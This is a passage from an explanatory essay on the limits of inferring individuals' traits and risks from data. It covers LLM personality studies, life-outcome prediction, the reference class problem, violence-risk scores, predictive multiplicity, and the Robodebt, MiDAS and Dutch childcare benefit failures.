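A second study by the same group, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), used diaries from 108 people, who each recorded about 15 entries of roughly a minute. Six models rated each entry for signs of psychological problems, such as negative emotion, social withdrawal and impulsiveness. The average correlation with people's own reports was 0.42 for differences between people. This is a strong result for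 15 minutes of speech and models with no special training, and it is about as high as the best correlations for personality in the meta-analyses. Yet at that correlation, the models would place only about 64% of people on the correct side of the median. Their judgments can therefore be as accurate as researchers expect from a well-informed observer and still be a poor basis for a confident statement about one person.

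The diaries also allowed a test of the harder inference from the previous section, about changes within a person. The average correlation was 0.28. At that correlation, a model that rated someone as more troubled than usual on a given day would be right about 59% of the time. This is better than chance, and it doesn't depend on ergodicity, because it comes from repeated measurements of the same people.

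Several differences could help explain why the diaries worked better than the interviews. The diary prompt asked people to describe how they had behaved and felt during the most significant event of their day. The researchers also averaged several models over many days, and compared the results with an 81-question daily survey instead of a test with two questions per trait.

There is better evidence that the topic of a conversation matters. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to one of three randomly assigned versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4. The first had secret instructions to assess the user's personality while making the conversation feel natural. The second tried to get to know the user, and the third was an ordinary helpful assistant. GPT-4 then rated each user's personality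 from the transcript. The average correlation with a 60-question personality test was 0.44 for the first version, 0.22 for the second and 0.12 for the third. Users found the first version as natural and pleasant as the second.

Most commercial chatbots resemble the third version, but people use them for months and sometimes discuss private matters. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model to sort users into three levels of each trait, and it did better than random guessing in multiple cases. For extraversion, its accuracy in conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. That would raise a baseline of 33% to 48%, or one of 42% to 60%, so the model would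 still misclassify a large share of users even on a revealing topic.

Training a model on people's test scores can improve its predictions much more than better prompts can. In the follow-up to the interview study, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two training runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. Results for extraversion changed considerably between the runs, and openness was generally hard to predict. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports, for written answers, that agreement was weakest for untrained models and strongest for trained ones.

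A correlation of 0.72 would place about 76% of people on the correct side of the median, but part of it may be a between-group correlation. The participants came from five earlier studies (of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had experienced an injury or trauma, first-year students, and other adults), and the interview questions differed between studies. If the groups' average scores also differ, a model can do well by identifying an interview as a firefighter's and predicting the firefighters' average. Only the correlations within each group would show how well the model distinguishes one firefighter from another.

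The table below puts several of these results on the same scale, again assuming bell curves.

| Trait and evidence | Correlation | Reduction in a person's range | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from Likes | 0.75 | 34% | 77% |
| Personality, from a chatbot that probes for it | 0.44 | 10% | 65% |
| Income, from Likes and status updates | 0.43 | 10% | 64% |
| Psychological problems, from two to three weeks of diaries | 0.42 | 9% | 64% |
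| Conscientiousness, from an interview (best untrained model) | 0.25 | 3% | 58% |
| Personality, from a chatbot getting to know the user | 0.22 | 2% | 57% |
| Personality, from an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 1% | 54% |

### Would more data close the gap?

More data about a person helps at first. Kosinski and colleagues found that a single random Like was enough to predict better than chance, and that each additional Like helped less than the one before. Interviews show a similar pattern. In Zhu, Jin and Coifman's *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), an earlier version of the interview study, a model given only the first 100 words produced correlations below 0.06 for most traits. The correlations peaked at 0.22 with 1,000 words, and the complete interviews, which averaged almost 3,000 words, gave no improvement over that.

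Researchers have tested the limits of rich data most thoroughly with surveys. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The measure of success was *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best *R*² for school grades was 0.19, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that an expert had chosen.

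This task is closer to predicting what someone will do than to inferring a user's current personality. The outcomes lay six years in the future, and the data came from surveys and tests instead of clicks.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the predictions failed. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades were close to its predictions. The main interviewer for each family did not know the predicted or actual grades.

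One of the children, called Bella in the study, had a stable early childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for the predictions. She began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Another child, Charles, attended an online school and usually did well when he worked in the dining room under his parents' supervision. During the term the study measured, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother found out and moved him back upstairs.

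Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula to separate two sources of error. If *Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything recorded about a person and *f*(*X*) is the prediction, then:

average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average variance of *Y* among people with the same *X* + average of (mean of *Y* among people with the same *X* − *f*(*X*))²

The first part on the right is irreducible error, which exists because people with identical records can have different outcomes. The second part is learning error, which arises when a model gets the average for those people wrong. Suppose that half of the students with a certain record have a grade average of 2.0 and the other half have 4.0. The best possible prediction is 3.0, which is one point off for every student, so the irreducible error is 1. If a model predicts 2.5 instead, its average squared error is 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

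A better model or more training examples can reduce only the learning error. This also applies to new language models, which may well extract more from a chat history than the models in these studies did. Reducing the irreducible error requires recording different information about each person or predicting a different outcome. Some useful information may not exist yet, as with the death of Bella's father. Other information exists but was never recorded, or was recorded in survey categories that are too coarse. From their interviews, Lundberg and colleagues could not identify a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

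Still, low scores in a competition don't prove that life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that researchers must rule out other explanations before concluding this, such as too few training examples or missing important features. In the Challenge, the models learned from 2,121 families, with about six times as many features as families, so learning error could have been considerable.

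Because the Challenge's six outcomes might have been unusually difficult to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*. The outcomes included health, friendships, school experiences and family finances, and the researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each one. The median *R*² was 0.03, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. For 31% of the outcomes, the predictions were no better than guessing the average.

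Complex models also added little. Cantrell and colleagues compared the best procedure for each outcome with a regression that used a single feature, and the median improvement in *R*² was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median *R*² was 0.35, the median improvement was still only 0.06. The study used 2,121 families, so it does not rule out better results from much larger datasets. Cantrell and colleagues expect larger samples to help, with diminishing returns, and say that newer kinds of models still need testing.

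Researchers have used digital twins to test whether a large amount of psychological information improves predictions about one person. A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, based on information about that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, 279 of them about personality. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance, such as whether people would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the model had only demographic information and 0.08 when it had no information about the person. The additional answers therefore helped the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 would still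 place only 56% of people on the correct side of the median.

Other studies of digital twins have reported much better results, partly because they used a different measure. Peng and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 twins, based on two-hour interviews, that calculated correlations across questions for each person. Such a correlation can be high even if a twin captures nothing individual. Most people agree more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy paying taxes, and a generic twin would reproduce that pattern. Testing whether twins capture the differences between people requires comparing answers to the same question across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both measures for a set of 17 decision-making tasks. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of the correlations across people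 were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

Zhang and Ma also varied the information that the twins received. When predicting answers to a personality test, twins given only the most relevant information did nearly as well as twins given everything, while twins given only demographic information did worse. The amount of data about a person is therefore a poor guide to how much a system can infer, because a few answers that bear directly on a trait can reveal more about it than years of unrelated clicks.

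### Why some traits are easier to infer

Gender and ethnicity were the easiest traits to infer from Likes, and age was the easiest of those measured on a scale. One reason is that men and women, or people of different generations, often like different things, so many of a person's Likes support the same inference. Introverts and extraverts overlap much more in their tastes. Another reason is that people often reveal their gender, ethnicity and approximate age directly. Hinds and Joinson point out that these traits may be fairly easy to infer when people disclose them or appear in photographs, but much harder when people hide them or pretend to be someone else.

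Even for age, the remaining uncertainty was large. Users in the Likes study were on average about 26, with a standard deviation of 10 years. A correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual age leaves a prediction error with a standard deviation of 6.6 years, so a 95% range would be the estimate plus or minus about 13 years. That can distinguish most teenagers from most retirees, but it can't show whether a particular user is 16 or 19.

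Stable traits are easier to infer than ones that change, which Kosinski and colleagues suggest is one reason relationship status was harder to predict than gender or sexual orientation. They give a similar explanation for satisfaction with life, where the correlation was only 0.17. People's answers to the life satisfaction questionnaire depend partly on their mood at the time, but their Likes accumulate over years.

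Stable traits are also easier to infer when a system has an earlier record of them. The most predictable outcomes for Cantrell and colleagues included the teenager's height and weight, whether their parents were married to each other, and the household's income, with *R*² values between 0.49 and 0.63. Predicting these doesn't require much insight into a person. The child's sex and how tall they were for their age at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the best of the complex models. Similarly, a shopping site doesn't need much insight to infer that a customer who buys dog food every month has a dog, since the trace is close to being the trait itself.

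General tendencies are easier to predict than particular events. Cantrell and colleagues found a median *R*² of 0.06 for scales that combine several answers, such as a measure of material hardship, and 0.02 for other outcomes. When researchers combine answers about several events, the chance influences on each event partly cancel out. An inference that a household has trouble paying its bills is therefore more reliable than an inference that it missed last month's rent.

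Intentions are a special case because people often know and can report them. Cantrell and colleagues describe research by Sivak and colleagues on predicting who would have or adopt a child. A small survey gave better predictions than official records on many more people, largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children.

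## Does one person have a probability of their own?

A prediction about one person borrows the rate of some group of similar people, and everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that a bank wants to know the chance that a customer, Nora, will miss a loan payment in the coming year. Nora owns her home, and she mostly uses the bank's app between midnight and 4 a.m. The bank has these (invented) records of past customers:

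| Group | Customers | Missed a payment | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
| Night-time app users | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Homeowners who use the app at night | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

Nora belongs to all three groups. She would probably get the loan if her chance were put at 3%, but might not at 12%. The smallest group takes account of both facts about her, but eight customers are too few to reveal much. If they are a random sample, the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 47%. Adding Nora's age, job and zip code would shrink the group until only she was left, and there would be no rate to calculate because she hasn't had the loan yet.

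Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of similar cases used to calculate a person's probability. Different classes produce different probabilities, and the data don't determine which one is Nora's own.

Sometimes one reference class is clearly better than another. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was a member. He was also Black, like most of the attendants and few of the members. But every attendant wore a uniform, so anyone who judged by clothing instead of race would have known he was not an attendant.

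The choice is harder in another of their examples. Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who worked as a toll booth operator in New Jersey, was caught at John F. Kennedy Airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. This was possibly one of his eight smuggling trips, and the court had to estimate how much he had carried in total. A government statistician used data on Nigerian drug smugglers caught at the same airport between September 1990 and December 1991. Data on smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers who lived in New Jersey, or toll booth operators would each have given a different estimate.

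### Why changing the definition of probability doesn't help

The problem is easiest to see for frequentists, who define probability as the rate at which an outcome occurs in a class of cases. On that definition, Nora has no probability until somebody chooses a class. Many philosophers took this as a reason to reject frequentism. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rival interpretations have their own versions of the problem:

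- The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.
- The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim. The answer then depends on which evidence about Nora goes in, and how someone describes it.
- The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a situation to produce an outcome, which depends on what counts as part of the situation.
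- The subjective interpretation treats probability as a person's degree of belief. If beliefs have to match known frequencies, somebody must decide which frequencies. If they only have to be consistent with each other, the problem disappears, but then 3%, 12% and 90% are all acceptable beliefs about Nora.

Hájek argues that an interpretation of probability can avoid the reference class problem only by ceasing to be a guide to what people should believe and do.

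Hájek also offers a partial solution. If all probabilities are conditional, then "the probability that Nora misses a payment" is an incomplete phrase, like "the distance to Paris". The probability given that she owns a home and the probability given that she uses the app at night can both be correct, so there is no puzzle about which is the true one. But the bank still has to choose one to act on, and he concedes that this part of the problem remains.

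Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies that it isn't really a problem. On this account every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects certain facts about a situation and turns them into a number. The purpose of such numbers is to predict how many events in a set will happen. If *y* is 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, the predictions *p* are calibrated on a set of *d* events when

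*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*<sub>d</sub> = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*<sub>d</sub>

This definition is broader than the one used so far, which applies the same test only to sets of events with equal predictions. If a bank's predictions for 1,000 loans add up to 80, and 80 borrowers miss a payment, the bank can price its loans correctly without knowing who those 80 will be. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so a forecaster can choose one that is calibrated on the sets that matter for the decision, and can check this on past cases. Höltgen shows that if a method overestimates by 20 percentage points on average across a large population, at most 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would make the error look smaller than 5 points.

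This is a good answer for the bank, which makes thousands of loans and cares about the total, but Nora will take out only one. Höltgen accepts that single decisions with high stakes are harder, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, where it would be too much to assume that a handful of predictions will be calibrated.

Adding more groups to the list can't completely close the gap. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Hu points out that for any imperfect predictor, there is a group made up of the people it gets wrong. For example, among people who scored 12% and then missed a payment, the actual rate of missed payments is 100%. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group a person belongs to. Hu criticizes the common claim that if a score is calibrated for each racial group, it "means the same thing" for a Black person as for a white person. That claim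 assumes that race is the right reference class for the individual, which Hu argues nobody has justified.

Nobody can tell in advance who is in Hu's group, so the bank can't use it, and the argument gives the bank no reason to change its estimate for Nora. But the argument does mean that calibration, even within many groups, can't make 12% a fact about her.

### The dispute over violence-risk scores

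Forensic psychologists have argued for years about whether anyone can calculate the uncertainty in one person's risk. Courts and hospitals use scoring instruments to estimate the chance that someone who has been violent will be violent again. One such instrument, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts people into nine categories. In the sample researchers used to develop it, 35% of the 116 people in the fifth category committed another violent act.

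In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke published two 95% confidence intervals for each category, one for the group's rate and one for an individual's risk. In the fifth category, the group interval was 27% to 44% and the individual interval was 3% to 91%. The individual intervals were about as wide in the other categories. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals, and critics of such instruments have often cited the finding in psychology and law.

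Both intervals come from a formula that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. If a share *p* of *n* people have the outcome, the interval runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 116, the result is 27% to 44%. For the individual intervals, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept *p* = 0.35 and changed *n* to 1.

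But a sample of one person can't have a rate of 35%, because that person either was violent again or wasn't. The altered formula also gives a wide interval when the probability is known exactly. A card drawn from a shuffled deck has exactly a 75% chance of not being a diamond, yet the formula with *n* = 1 gives 12% to 99%. The interval is wide because *n* was changed to 1, regardless of how precisely the risk is known.

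Mossman and Sellke (2007) made this objection in a letter to the journal, *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean when we know only a person's category. Suppose the law allows confinement only if the risk is above 50%. If someone's category has an estimated rate of 35%, the sensible decision is not to confine them, and unknown differences between members of the category don't change that. Those differences do matter if the decision can wait, because they affect how useful it would be to collect more information. In their reply, Hart and colleagues admitted some of the statistical faults but said these were irrelevant to their conclusion. They blamed the developers of the instruments, and said that a method such as logistic regression would have made it possible to calculate proper intervals for individuals.

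Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, showed that no standard statistical method could have done this with the available data. They separated four things that the debate had mixed together. A group's risk is the average of its members' risks. An individualized risk, which these instruments estimate, is the risk of a group chosen to resemble the person. An individual risk is one person's own and may differ from that of everyone else in the group. The outcome is what happens.

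Their proof uses two imaginary populations. In one, every person has a 60% chance of being violent again. In the other, 60% of people are certain to be violent again and 40% are certain not to be. If we draw two people at random from the first population, the chance that both are violent again is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, the chance that exactly one is violent is 48%, and the chance that neither is violent is 16%. The chances are the same in the second population. Larger samples can't distinguish the populations either. With one outcome per person, the data look the same whether individual risks are all equal or as different as possible, so the data can't support an interval for how far one person's risk lies from the group's.

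Repeated outcomes would separate the two populations. If researchers could observe people over five comparable periods, everyone in the second population would have the same result all five times, while most people in the first would have mixed results. Such repeated observation is possible for migraines and epileptic seizures, since a patient's history shows how often they occur. It is also possible for some behavioral data. If a customer's habits are stable, a shop can use their previous Fridays to estimate the chance that they will order something on a Friday. In that sense, a person can have a measurable probability of their own. But a first missed payment happens only once, and divorce is too rare in one person's life to estimate its probability this way.

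The individual intervals are therefore invalid, and the conclusion drawn from them is unsupported. Imrey and Dawid found related errors in later papers by the same group, which used regression formulas instead of Wilson's. Violence rates rose steadily across the nine categories, from none of the 11 people in the lowest to all nine in the highest, so the categories are clearly informative. Using that trend, Imrey and Dawid could distinguish five levels of risk, where Hart, Michie and Cooke had found three.

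Some of the original worries remain. The group rates are uncertain, especially in small categories, although more data would help. People in the same category may have very different risks, and a record of one outcome per person can't show whether they do. Even if a person's risk were known to be exactly 35%, the outcome would still be uncertain. Anyone who described everyone in the fifth category as a future violent offender would have been wrong for 65% of them.

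### What Wisconsin requires judges to be told

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a version of this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Before sending Eric Loomis to prison, a judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued, among other things, that using scores built on group data violated his right to an individualized sentence.

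The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings in any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. One warning is that the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Others are that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that its developers had designed it for decisions made after sentencing.

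The warning about group data is right if "identify" means knowing who will reoffend. But the same warning would apply equally to a judge's own experience with earlier defendants, and it doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give a score. It would be more useful to tell the judge the reoffending rate among people with the same score and how many people that rate is based on.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

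Two machine learning models can be equally accurate overall and return different numbers for the same person. This can happen even though each model takes in everything on record about the person and so seems to avoid the choice of a reference class. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. For models that answer only yes or no, the usual definition starts with all the models whose error rate is within a small margin of a baseline model's. Predictive multiplicity exists if any of them classifies even one person differently from the baseline.

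Chang and colleagues describe a study in which Kent and Shah compared three established scores for the risk of heart disease. The scores use similar risk factors, but researchers built them from different datasets. Guidelines recommended aspirin only for people at high risk. When Kent and Shah applied the scores to a nationally representative population, the recommendation depended on the choice of score for at least 60% of the people who might have received aspirin.

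Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules out some of these disagreements. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups listed in advance. Nora's bank could require the predictions to match the actual rates among homeowners, night-time app users and dozens of other groups. It would then not have to choose between 3% and 12% for Nora, because it could give her any number consistent with an average of 3% for all homeowners and 12% for all night-time users. But the groups have to be large enough to measure, and many different sets of individual numbers satisfy the same averages, so two multicalibrated models can still disagree about Nora.

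### Using a disagreement to correct both models

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that if two models disagree substantially about many people, data on those people as a group can prove at least one of the models wrong.

Suppose that two models predict missed payments for 1,000 customers, and the bank then learns what happened:

| Customers | Model A | Model B | Actually missed a payment |
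|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for whom A is higher | 40% | 20% | 80 (40%) |
| 200 for whom B is higher | 20% | 40% | 80 (40%) |
| 600 for whom they agree | 5% | 5% | 30 (5%) |

Both models have a Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.1325, so neither can be chosen as the more accurate one. Averaging their predictions would give a probability of 30% to 400 people whose actual rate was 40%.

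The procedure looks separately at the customers for whom A is higher and those for whom B is higher. In the first group, A predicts 80 missed payments and B predicts 40. The records show that B is wrong, so the procedure raises B's prediction by 20 points for everyone in the group. In the other group, A is wrong, so the procedure raises A's predictions by 20 points. The models now agree about all 1,000 customers, and each has a Brier score of 0.1245.

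The same reasoning works for any two models. Suppose they differ by more than *ε* for a share *α* of the population. Either the people for whom A is higher or those for whom B is higher must make up at least *α*/2 of the population. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than *ε*, so at least one is off by *ε*/2 or more. Correcting a model's average error in a group lowers its Brier score by the group's share of the population times the square of the error, which here is at least

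(*α*/2) × (*ε*/2)² = *αε*²/8

The procedure then compares the corrected models and repeats the step until the share of people for whom they differ by more than *ε* is below *α*. It must eventually stop because a Brier score can't fall below zero. Roth and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate models can't disagree substantially if neither can be improved. Predictive multiplicity persists in practice partly because developers search within one type of model, such as decision trees of limited depth, and the corrected model may not be of that type.

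The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but it stops once they do, even if both are still far from the truth. Both models now give 40% to each of the 200 customers in the first group. Each customer may really have had a 40% chance of missing a payment, or 80 may have been certain to miss one and 120 certain to pay. One outcome per customer can't distinguish these cases, for the same reason as with the violence data. A correction also changes the prediction for everyone in a group by the same amount. If Nora is in the first group and her circumstances make a missed payment very unlikely, Model B's original 20% was more accurate for her than the new 40%.

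Reconciled models may also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine two such models that agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, but not for someone called Kasey. Roth and colleagues can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They answer that such people are few enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever prediction is more favorable to them.

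That answer depends on having enough data to make the disputed group small. By Roth and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that two models agree to within ten points for 90% of people takes roughly 200 million records, and the tighter agreement in Kasey's example would take more than 20 trillion. These are worst-case figures, and real models may come to agree with much less data. Roth and colleagues describe the amount required as remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models.

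Both sides also have to accept the same data. If reoffending is measured by arrests, and the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, two reconciled models will produce the same distorted risk estimates.

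## What happened when governments treated such inferences as facts?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, estimated what welfare recipients had earned, compared the estimate with what they had reported, and calculated a debt from the difference. It used a fixed rule and simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It also produced no probabilities, whereas an official who sees a risk score of 35% can at least tell that the person may be harmless.

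The behavioral traces were tax records. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income. Employers report pay to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole year. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), explained in an overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) that the computer divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the result for a fortnight exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the system assumed an overpayment.

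### A year's pay, spread evenly

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in one half of the year and nothing in the other. They claim benefits only while out of work and truthfully report no income for those fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 each | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |
| Error | −A$1,000 each | +A$1,000 each |

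The averages add up to the correct total for the year because the errors cancel. But this person received benefits only in the fortnights without work, when averaging always overstated their income. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Averaging then implies that the person should have received A$50 instead of A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, which creates a debt of A$5,850 when they actually owe nothing. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, here another A$585.

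The rule gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. Officials applied the rule to people on benefits, many of whom are in that position and often need support because their work is irregular.

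### Guilty unless you have the payslips

The department had compared the same two sets of records for years before Robodebt. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer looked for an explanation, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, officials planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, and by late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 notices a week. The Royal Commission found that the largest change was that officials could now use the tax figure to raise a debt even when neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

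Recipients therefore had to prove their earnings, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Nobody had warned recipients that if they confirmed the year's total online, the system would average it, which could leave them with a debt.

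Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who had been given a chance to explain and hadn't. Silence can be evidence of a debt, but only if people who owe nothing usually reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with.

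The department rolled out the online system without properly evaluating the pilots. Later it could have checked the system against the decisions of the tribunal that heard appeals, whose members repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the individual cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited that report for years. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law.

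### The legal finding and the repayments

In November 2019 the Federal Court of Australia declared in *Amato* that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That month, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. According to the court's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million.

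These totals count debts that lacked valid evidence. Some of the people may have owed part of the money, but nobody knows how many did, because the government never established what most of them had earned each fortnight.

Documents that the Royal Commission made public led to a second claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered. People from whom the government recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750, and others who show they suffered a loss can take A$1,000.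 Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. The court expected the last fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individually assessed ones by July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that Parliament passed a law in September 2026 exempting the payments from tax and income tests.

Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News. That figure matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

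### Michigan inferred an intention

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) also followed programmed rules. But while Robodebt inferred that people owed money, MiDAS made the more serious inference that they had committed fraud, which requires an intention to deceive.

When two pieces of information conflicted, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system could stop payment and create a case that established an overpayment and a fraud penalty, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023). It also sent the person a questionnaire. Some false conflicts again came from averaging. The agency spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the quarter, so someone who lost their job in the sixth week seemed to have worked, and hidden it, in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Records described in GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System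 Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* indicate that the system often lacked data it needed to judge a case.

People had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the state's auditor, many of the accused had never received a notice.

Unlike Australia, Michigan eventually went back and checked. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

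| How the finding was made | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The positive predictive value of the computer-only findings was therefore about 15%, meaning that about 85% of them were wrong. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that examined only some of the cases. The full review is the better source.

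In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone, so the system often identified a real overpayment but wrongly inferred fraud. Someone who misunderstands a question can give the same wrong answer as someone who lies, and no rule based only on the form can distinguish them. Averaging mattered more among the cases with staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in one batch to averaging, and noted that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice.

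The lower reversal rate for investigated cases suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although those cases may also have differed from the start. Investigators had still handled nearly 10,000 of the findings that the state later reversed. Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer relies on the same averaged wages.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It refunded more than $20.8 million after the review. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records final approval of a settlement for another $20 million.

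### The Dutch model learned from past cases

The Dutch system was the only one of the three that used machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Its inputs included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and people with low incomes or without Dutch nationality tended to score higher. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why the model had picked a family, so at the outset they knew only that the model had flagged it.

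The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, so the tax authority did not need to know whether an applicant was Dutch. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

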